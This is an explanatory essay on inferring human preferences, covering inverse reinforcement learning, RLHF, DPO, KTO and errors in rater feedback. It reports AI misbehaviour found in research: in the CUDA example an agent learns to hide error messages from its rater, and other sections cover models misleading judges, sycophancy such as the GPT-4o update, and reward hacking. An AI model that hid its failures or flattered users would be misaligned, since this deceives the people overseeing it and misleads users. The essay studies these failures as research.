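Christiano and colleagues knew they were simplifying, and say in a footnote that it would also be reasonable to infer the human's discount function. Their references omit the Oxford paper on ignorant and inconsistent agents, but this doesn't suggest that they were unaware of Evans's research. They thank Evans for reading drafts and cite a 2016 workshop paper he wrote with Salvatier, Leike and David Krueger about agents that incur a penalty for observing their rewards.

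With 700 comparisons from people, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on most of eight simulated robotics tasks. The backflips took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. People had to keep comparing clips throughout training, because a policy could otherwise exploit gaps in what the reward model had learned. In Pong, for example, a policy trained only on early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies.

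### From clips to chatbots

The same procedure can train a language model if people compare written answers instead of clips. In 2022 OpenAI used human rankings of answers to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A reward model learned from the rankings to score whole answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model but keeps the choice rule. Language model training usually maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a weight β on the penalty. For any reward function r, the best policy π then gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the starting model. Solving for the reward gives:

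r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when the formula for r is substituted into the comparison rule. The language model can therefore learn from comparisons directly. Suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The comparison rule then gives an 80 per cent probability that a rater would prefer A. If raters prefer A more often than that, further training raises the probability of A relative to B.

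*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) predicts that people prefer action sequence A to action sequence B with odds of π(A)^α to π(B)^α, where π is the probability that the policy gives to each sequence. This is softmax again, with the logarithm of that probability as the utility. *SP3O* (2026) also trains a policy without a reward model, using comparisons of short segments to estimate how much more reward one segment earned than the other. Inverting the softmax rule gives one such estimate. If 73 of 100 evaluators prefer segment A to segment B, the estimated difference in reward is log(73/27), or about 1.

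Other changes reduced the number of human judgments needed. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, a language model compares two answers according to written principles, and its choices train the reward model. People write the principles but do not have to judge each pair. By 2025 developers were also using checkable rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. These rewards need no model of a rater, but they are of little use for deciding whether a reply to the regretful smoker is kind or helpful, which still takes someone's judgment.

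*Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) extends the choice rule to other kinds of feedback. It treats many kinds of human behaviour as approximately rational choices from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. For example, someone who switches off a robot could have let it continue, so the robot should infer that what it was about to do had a very low reward. Comparisons are the simplest case because the person sees both options.

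### Judging needs less planning than doing

The best-documented reason for using comparisons is that people can often judge how well a task was done even when they can't do it themselves. Christiano and colleagues put this first in their list of requirements, and Leike, Krueger and colleagues made it one of the two assumptions behind their research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Someone judging a result doesn't have to work out which actions lead to a good one, as they would if they were demonstrating the task. They can leave that to the AI system, which may then find better ways to do the task than they know.

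Leike and colleagues also point out that actions can be an inefficient way to communicate preferences. Telling a machine that you want coffee at eight every morning is easier than making it yourself for several days while the machine watches.

Comparisons also avoid much of the trouble with hyperbolic discounting. Suppose that, when she has no craving, the smoker reads descriptions of two possible lives, one with cigarettes and one without. Neither offers an immediate temptation, so she can choose the one she prefers overall. In the 2017 experiments, discounting within a clip would have made almost no difference, because with *k* = 1 and delay measured in days, a two-second delay lowers an outcome's value by about 0.002 per cent.

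This makes it reasonable to leave out the rater's planning, but not the rater's beliefs. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a person who asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the booking software and replaces another customer's name. The person sees a reservation and gives it a thumbs up, which they would not have done if they had known about the hack. An observer who modelled false beliefs, as the Oxford researchers did, could avoid concluding that the person approves of hacking.

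The two papers explain why their authors preferred judgments to demonstrations, but neither claims that judges make only random errors. So it is a plausible conjecture that researchers ignored bias because judging seemed easy. The conjecture is more plausible for bias from discounting than for bias from false beliefs.

### Scale and the cost of labels

The Oxford software enumerated every possible agent on a small street map. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would scale to large problems. Their policies learned Atari games from images of the screen, a setting with too many possible games and players to enumerate.

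Inverse reinforcement learning was hard to use partly because of the data it needs. Steinhardt and Evans explain that it usually requires a known model of how actions change the world, and records that separate what the person did from the situation they were in. These requirements are reasonable for a driver parking a car, because the car can record the controls and a simulator can model their effects. But a YouTube video or a history book provides neither. In a comparison, the only human action is the choice between two clips, which the computer records exactly. The world in the clips can be as complicated as a video game without making the rater's choice harder to model.

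This explains well why nobody trained chatbots with the Oxford software, but it is a less convincing reason for dropping the idea, which didn't depend on exact enumeration. By 2016 other researchers had combined inverse reinforcement learning with deep neural networks, as Christiano and colleagues mention, and someone could have tried to add biases to those methods. When Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn biases in 2019, it lost more accuracy than it gained. The technical difficulty was therefore real, but this was a single attempt, and a small one by the standards of the companies that train language models.

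Human labels were also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would take about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari experiment cost about $25. On most Atari games, human answers worked about as well as perfect answers generated from the game's score, or slightly worse. A set of human answers was often as useful as a set of perfect answers 40 per cent smaller. When labels are this cheap, buying more of them to offset random errors is simpler than modelling the rater, though extra labels will not correct an error that most raters share.

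### What counted as success

The smoker's case is difficult because nobody knows in advance what she values. In the 2017 experiments, the researchers knew the goal in advance. The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and judged clips by it. Christiano and colleagues then measured the policy's performance on the task's real reward, such as the score in a game. For new tasks such as the backflip, they compared the clips themselves and then watched the result. It didn't matter in either case whether the person comparing clips valued the task for its own sake.

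Researchers sometimes examined the reward function itself, not only outputs. Leike and colleagues reproduce a comparison of learned rewards with the true scores in nine Atari games. The two agreed well in some games, including Beamrider and Q\*bert, and poorly in others, including Breakout and Private Eye. But the standard was still the game's score, and a model of temptation could not have improved the match if the raters were not tempted.

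There is good evidence of how researchers measured success, but it is harder to show that their measures caused the neglect. The measures would at least have removed an incentive, because a researcher who added hyperbolic discounting to a reward model would have had more work and probably no better score to report.

### Doubts about inferring values from behaviour

Some researchers lost confidence in the older approach, but Armstrong and Mindermann published their theorems after the 2017 paper, too late to explain the original decision to use comparisons. Christiano had already argued in a 2015 post that separating good human decisions from bad ones was a hard, open problem. He also recommended more theoretical research on the difficulty and more attention to modelling mistakes, so the post is not evidence that he had given up on the subject, though it may have made comparisons look more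 attractive.

In 2018, Leike and colleagues credited the Oxford paper with relaxing some assumptions about human rationality, but cited the impossibility theorem to argue that the problem cannot be solved in full generality. They listed this as a shortcoming of inverse reinforcement learning, but the theorem applies equally to comparisons. A rater who always picks the clip they like less gives the same answers as a rater with the opposite preferences who always picks the clip they like more. Reward modelling avoids the problem by assuming that raters are usually right, and an observer of ordinary behaviour could assume something similar.

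Evans had also become more cautious. In Davey (2018), *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Evans says of the Oxford work that "one of our results in a sense is realizing that this is very difficult". The interview gives the example of someone who promises to clean the house but goes to a party instead. The person may have given in to temptation or may value living for the moment, and an algorithm that only observes behavior cannot tell which.

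Shah's view changed too. In the interview with Filan, Shah recalls starting from the idea that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function, so researchers had to give it the right one. By 2020 Shah pictured an AI system that, if asked to design a city, would read books on urban planning, survey future residents and check its plans with the person who requested them. Much less than a fifth of its information would come from watching people attempt the task. In the comments on *IRL in general environments*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who wrote the Value Learning series that Shah edited describes using inverse reinforcement learning to find "the one true utility function" as a plan that "we aren't even investigating".

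These doubts explain why particular researchers changed direction, but researchers did not generally agree that the approach had failed. Another commenter in the same discussion quotes a 2018 article in which Stuart Russell, a pioneer of inverse reinforcement learning, says that machines will need to "invert" actual human behaviour to learn people's preferences. Russell named understanding the preferences of real humans as one of two main difficulties under study.

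### What language models already know

A robot told to clean a room might knock down a carefully built house of cards. Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, recalls worrying about this around 2015, when a robot had no way to predict that people would value such things. Google's language model Gemini can now answer that the owner probably wants to keep the house of cards. It learned this from text, without anyone inferring a utility function from the owner's behaviour.

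This could explain why few developers returned to models of human planning after 2017, but it cannot explain the choice made that year. The policies then started with random settings, and the first clips that people compared showed more or less random movements. In 2018, Leike and colleagues suggested that existing prose and video contained much useful information about human intentions, and estimated that annotating all the full-length films listed on the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million. Language models used the prose without such annotations.

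Dragan thinks it is still hard to turn this knowledge into a training target. In one example, a model is asked whether to make people believe they are happy when improving their lives would be too costly. It answers no when told to give a yes or no and then explain, but yes when told to give only a yes or no. A developer who used the model's answers as rewards would have to decide which wording to trust. Developers therefore still train reward models on human feedback, even when the language model may be able to detect that the feedback is misleading.

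*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests that language models have roughly learned concepts such as helpfulness, but would on their own be poor models of human beings. Both sources give expert opinions about what language models have learned, but neither shows that developers neglected models of bias for this reason.

### The original researchers move on

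The Oxford group's interests were already changing before the 2017 paper. In September 2016 Kumar listed two new projects. In one, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Krueger wanted to predict the judgments people would reach after long deliberation. Such judgments are hard to collect, so an AI system would have to learn mostly from signals that are easier to collect, such as quick reactions. In the other, Evans, Stuhlmüller and David Abel were studying reinforcement learning with a human teacher. They expected a small amount of human feedback to be especially valuable where a single action could do permanent damage.

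The first of these projects still concerned human error, but the aim was now to work out what a person would decide with more time, rather than which bias had produced their choice. The project also brought the group closer to reward modelling, and Krueger became a co-author of the 2018 research programme.

By October 2018 Stuhlmüller was president of Ought, a research nonprofit. Davey reports that Evans and Stuhlmüller had started a project on amplification, Christiano's proposal that people use AI systems to help them think more deeply about decisions. They were also studying factored cognition, breaking a difficult task into small steps that people can understand. Evans said it was unclear how widely this would work, because people often rely on intuitions that are hard to break down. Evans later co-wrote TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of whether language models repeat common false beliefs, and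 Stuhlmüller went on to lead Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant.

The move is well documented, and it must have slowed work on the Oxford models, which depended on a few people. Its effect on the rest of the field can only be guessed at. Shah, Chan, Hong and others continued to study biased agents, and large companies still did not adopt their methods, so the original researchers' departure can be only part of the explanation.

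### The case for modelling human error after all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the softmax rule, which treats people's errors as random noise, is not enough for either actions or stated comparisons. They say that inferring people's preferences and values accurately requires richer models of bounded rationality.

They do not simply want to go back to the Oxford models, because a list of known biases depends on what psychologists happen to have discovered and may leave out something important. Instead, they propose resource rationality, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Someone who overestimates the risk of a plane crash may be judging from the few examples that come to mind, and someone who follows a habit avoids the effort of planning. An observer could start from the assumption that thinking takes time and effort, and work out which errors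 to expect.

This would also give more weight to decisions people make after longer thought. The smoker's decision to join a clinic after weeks of thinking about it would count for more than lighting a cigarette out of habit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the approach may avoid the impossibility theorem. It would do so as the Oxford models do, by assuming from the start that people are trying to get what they want. This assumption is reasonable and covers more kinds of error than a short list does.

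Dragan gives a reason to think comparisons need such a model too. A person with an addiction may give good ratings to an AI system that feeds it and bad ratings to one that tries to help them quit. Tracking uncertainty about the reward function would help with gaps in the data, but Dragan notes that it would not correct systematically biased feedback.

Milli shows that it can help to ask people a different question, namely which menu of options they prefer. In an economic model by Gul and Pesendorfer, a person first chooses a menu and later, under temptation, chooses from it. Suppose the smoker prefers a shop that sells only fruit to one that sells fruit and cigarettes. Someone who never felt tempted would have no reason to want the smaller menu. An observer who ignores temptation cannot recover what a tempted person wanted in the first stage. But if the person anticipates temptation correctly,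 an algorithm can recover those preferences for *n* items from a number of menu comparisons that grows in proportion to *n*² log *n*, or *n* log *n* for an approximate answer.

The method depends on people knowing their own weaknesses. The participants in Fedyk's experiment expected almost no lapses of their own, and people like them would see no need for a smaller menu. Another of Milli's methods requires less. Milli applied it to data from millions of Twitter users, assuming that one rare signal, such as clicking "don't show me this", was strong evidence of what a user valued. The method used that signal to learn how to interpret likes, replies and other behaviour, without anyone having to specify the errors behind each click.

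Modelling human error also has dangers. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn that an AI system that learns how people are irrational can exploit those people without giving them anything of value in return. A shop's recommendation system that predicted exactly when the smoker was most likely to give in could sell her more cigarettes. An assistant could use the same prediction to remind her of her plans at the right moment, so much of the risk depends on the system's goal.

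Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that both the Oxford models and reward models represent what a person wants with a single number for each outcome, although people sometimes cannot rank their options. For example, someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not find them equally good. The raters in the 2017 experiments could say that two clips were impossible to compare, but Christiano and colleagues left those answers out of the training data. Omitting them hardly matters for backflips, but it could discard the most important information a person gives about a choice between countries.

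Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling how people evaluate an option by several standards, and how they weigh those standards against each other when they can. They also propose a different goal for AI systems, which is to follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected have agreed on. An assistant for the smoker would follow agreed rules about when to remind her of her plans and when to leave her alone. It would still need some idea of what she wanted, but it would not have to act on every conclusion it drew from her behaviour.

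## Human error in the feedback given to current AI systems

Current AI systems learn about people mostly from judgments and clicks. Raters compare answers, chatbot users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and social media companies record what people read and share. The Oxford models covered ignorance, temptation and inconsistency over time, all of which could distort this feedback. Researchers have documented ignorance much better than the other two.

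### Raters who see only part of the work

An AI agent that installs software may run many commands while the user sees only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what a reward model learns from such a user's feedback. The user in their model follows the softmax rule but compares options based on beliefs about what happened, much like the ignorant agents of Evans and colleagues. The training procedure wrongly assumes that the user saw everything.

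In one example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card. The agent can add a short instruction that hides any error message. The penalty *r* is how much more the rater dislikes a hidden failure than a visible one.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
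| Agent stopped after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 |
| CUDA failed openly | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA failed and the agent hid the error | Drivers installed | −4 − *r* |

A rater who sees only "drivers installed" can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. If they give the hidden failure a probability of *p*, they value this log at 1 − *p*(5 + *r*). This is higher than the −4 for an open failure whenever *p* is below 5/(5 + *r*), or 83 per cent when *r* = 1. So a rater who is 80 per cent sure that the agent is hiding something still values the log at −3.8. The agent therefore learns to hide its errors, and more comparisons would only reinforce this behaviour.

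Extreme suspicion causes a different problem. If CUDA will probably fail to install, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a very suspicious rater gives that log a low rating, so the agent learns to attempt the risky installation to show that it is not hiding anything. Lang and colleagues prove that when the policy that looks best to the rater is not the truly best one, the rater overestimates it more than the best one, or it performs worse in order to be underestimated less, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

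They also tested whether modelling the rater's ignorance helps. In four simulated cases where ordinary training chose a poor policy, a version given the rater's exact beliefs chose the best policy in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine which policy was best. The fourth case failed for a similar reason. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the rater's answers can't show how much they would mind the suppression.

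Lang and colleagues prove that when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small errors in modelling a rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the values inferred. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's result for discount factors. A developer would still need to know what each rater believes about events the rater never saw, which is realistic for a four-row table but much harder for a log of several thousand lines.

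### Convincing answers that are wrong

Raters can also miss errors in the answers they judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training procedure based on reward models. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent.

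In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in that study's training. The code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could no longer be answered from them, and the reward model wasn't given the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When they fixed these faults and used a newer model in one version of the reading task, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other versions.

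The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that normal training teaches models to mislead people. It is better evidence that the judges made mistakes, since they accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before any of this training, even though they had the passage. The faulty reward model also illustrates the problem that Lang and colleagues describe, because it scored arguments about a text it was not given.

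Ordinary users seem to have similar trouble. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered difficult reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. For some participants the assistant always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that information, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent. Jones and colleagues conclude that people learned whether to trust their assistant only when they found out the correct answers. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

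In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of correct chatbot answers at 3.77 on average and incorrect ones at 3.62. Their trust fell sharply once they learned that an answer was wrong. A user who presses thumbs-up at the end of a chat usually hasn't had a chance to find out whether the answer was wrong.

### Approval and agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research on its origins. In HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from paid raters, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Human feedback may not be the only source, however. The review also cites a finding of sycophancy in models that had not yet been trained on human feedback, although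 a later test on OpenAI's models did not replicate it.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) also examined whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They used a language model to grade answers in three sets of human comparisons. When one answer was more agreeable, raters preferred it about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between models. They preferred it about 52 per cent of the time in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries to study differences in values.

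Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters still preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin equal to 23% of all comparisons. In Community Alignment, raters preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often, by a margin of 2%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback can reward flattery for particular kinds of claims and raters, but does not do so in general.

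A weak preference can have a large effect after training. Suppose two replies are equally likely at first and differ only in how agreeable they are, and a reward model has learned that raters prefer the agreeable one 59 per cent of the time. The difference in reward is log(59/41), or about 0.36. Under the usual training formula, with a penalty weight of 0.1 on moving away from the starting model, the odds of the agreeable reply are multiplied by *e*^3.6, and its share rises from 50 to 97 per cent. Real replies differ in many other ways, which would dilute the effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally analyses this kind of amplification for models that endorse a user's false belief.

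In one public example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment, quoted by Willison (2025), was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, although each had looked beneficial alone. The news report *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that some testers found the model slightly "off", but the company released it because users had responded well in trials comparing it with the old version.

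*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This resembles the problem of the smoker, who might give a thumbs-up in the evening to a chatbot that tells her one cigarette won't matter, then wish the next morning that it had said something else. But the episode doesn't cleanly test any model of temptation, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and some users may simply have believed the praise.

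Sycophancy continued after that update. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The profile had this effect without any further training, so modelling raters' errors better would not necessarily prevent it.

### Clicks that people may regret

Recommender systems choose what to show people next, and many learn from likes, shares and time spent. In a 2022 paper, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled a user with an impulsive system and a deliberate one. The impulsive system can make the user continue to the next item even when the deliberate system would stop. If this happens after half of all items, a user who meant to view one item views two on average. If it happens after 90 per cent of them, the average is ten. A company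 that measures only time spent would count the second case as a great success, even if the user regretted most of the visit.

This is a theoretical argument, so it doesn't show how often people regret what they click. In a 2023 study, Milli and other researchers asked Twitter users about posts from their own feeds. Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed more angry political posts and more hostility towards the other side than a chronological feed did. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility, but might also have shown people less from their political opponents.

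These results are consistent with people giving in to temptation, but other explanations are possible. Someone may reply to an infuriating post because they think it needs an answer, and people may tell a survey that they dislike such posts because that answer sounds better. The study shows that recommendations based on clicks can differ from those based on stated preferences, so a company has to decide which to follow.

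A "don't show me this" button can help with that decision, because Milli's method uses it to interpret users' other behaviour. In a simplified case, users press the button only on posts they don't value, and are equally likely to press it on any such post. The posts they hide are then a fair sample of all the posts they don't value.

Suppose that half of all posts are unwanted. The observer can then work out the last column below from the other two.

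| Behaviour | Share of hidden posts | Share of all posts | Implied share of valued posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| Like | 1% | 5% | 9% |

Replies are three times as common on unwanted posts as on valued ones, so a system should count a reply against showing similar posts. It should not treat replies as the same kind of engagement as likes, which are nine times as common on valued posts as on unwanted ones.

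The method depends heavily on people using the button to hide posts they don't want. If they rarely hide the posts that tempt them most, the hidden posts are not a fair sample of unwanted posts, and the system may treat tempting posts as welcome. Milli's assessment of whether the Twitter scores captured value was qualitative, so it does not establish that users were better off.

### Reward models that allow for error

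In 2024, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a way of training language models. It borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel each additional gain less. KTO uses answers that people have individually marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need comparisons between pairs of answers.

KTO's S-shaped value curve limits the influence of surprising labels. Suppose a rater marks an answer as good, but the model's implied reward for it is 6 units below the reference point. The curve's slope there is only 1 per cent of its maximum, so the label has almost no effect. Under direct preference optimization, which uses the ordinary comparison rule, a label that contradicts the model by 6 units has over 99 per cent of the maximum effect. KTO can therefore keep accidental clicks from affecting training,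 but it may also lose the correction when a rater has spotted one of the model's confident mistakes.

KTO's developers reported that it matched or beat direct preference optimization for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, despite using simpler labels. They also concluded that no single training rule was best in every setting. In the Oxford project, Evans and colleagues modelled a bias to infer what someone wanted apart from it, whereas KTO builds the bias into its measure of success.

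The plain rule learns one reward for everyone, but other methods allow raters to differ. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes one called LoRe, which learns a few basic reward functions that all raters share and gives each rater a set of weights on them. One function might reward brevity and another warmth. Once LoRe has learned the shared functions, it can fit a new rater from very few comparisons. But it treats all differences between raters as differences in preference, so a rater who falls for flattery would get a high weight on flattery, and a model personalised for them would flatter them more.

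Disagreement among raters can also signal unreliable feedback. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives rewards less weight where human annotations vary. This should help with ambiguous cases, but it can't detect an error that every rater makes.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, which cites the Oxford paper, models raters who don't examine every pair equally well. The log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to another are

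*b* + *a* × (difference in true value)

where *a* is the attention that the pair receives and *b* is any default leaning, such as a liking for longer answers. Attention works like the noise parameter α but can differ from pair to pair. An even split of votes may then mean that two answers are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that few people noticed. The plain comparison rule always assumes the first.

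Attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. In Xing's example, A is better than B, and B is better than C, but only the difference between B and C is easy to see. If each pair gets 100 votes, they could split roughly as follows.

| Pair | Votes for the better answer | Votes for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 40 |
| A and C | 60 | 40 |
| B and C | 88 | 12 |

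A wins 120 votes and B wins 128. When every pair has the same number of votes, the standard reward model ranks answers by their total votes, so it puts B first. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not change this. Xing also proves that comparisons alone cannot separate value, attention and default leanings, which is a version of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found in behaviour.

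Xing then looked for signs of varying attention in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes. If a single score per model explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of models would add up to zero. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in the votes broke this rule, while chance alone would produce an average of 2.5 per cent. The difference is statistically clear but small, since a single score loses only about 0.001 bits of information per vote after allowing for chance. Varying attention is only one possible cause, because the votes combine different people and questions. The votes therefore give developers little reason to replace the comparison rule when ranking whole models, though the average could hide rare and important errors.

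### Improving the feedback instead

A developer could keep the comparison rule and try to collect better judgments. None of these studies directly compares that approach with modelling the errors, but one reason to consider it is that a richer model of people can make the inferred preferences less accurate if the model is wrong. Milli studied people who choose their actions to teach a robot what they want, and proved that assuming they are teaching is less robust than assuming they simply pursue the reward. Experiments with human data supported the result.

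The easiest change is to give raters clearer instructions. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters label each sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, instead of choosing the answer they like better. They use online research or an AI fact-checking assistant, and they can skip sentences they can't judge. A pleasant tone should affect these labels less than it affects a choice between answers. The low figure for Community Alignment also suggests that the way researchers collect comparisons affects how much those comparisons reward agreement, though its conversations also differ from those in the other two datasets.

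AI assistance can help or mislead, depending on its form. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people to judge AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 57 per cent of them. Adding an explanation supporting each answer raised this to 66 per cent. With arguments for and against, acceptance stayed at 57 per cent, and people judged 60 per cent of the answers correctly instead of 54 per cent. Each group made only about 200 judgments, so this improvement could easily be due to chance.

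AI feedback avoids tired or hurried human raters, but it needs written criteria, and these can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small language model on scores from judges told either to emphasise or to suppress each value. Emphasising the values increased inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. With randomly chosen values, agreement sometimes rose and sometimes fell. A developer can at least read and rewrite such criteria, which is easier than finding out what thousands of human raters believed when they gave their ratings.
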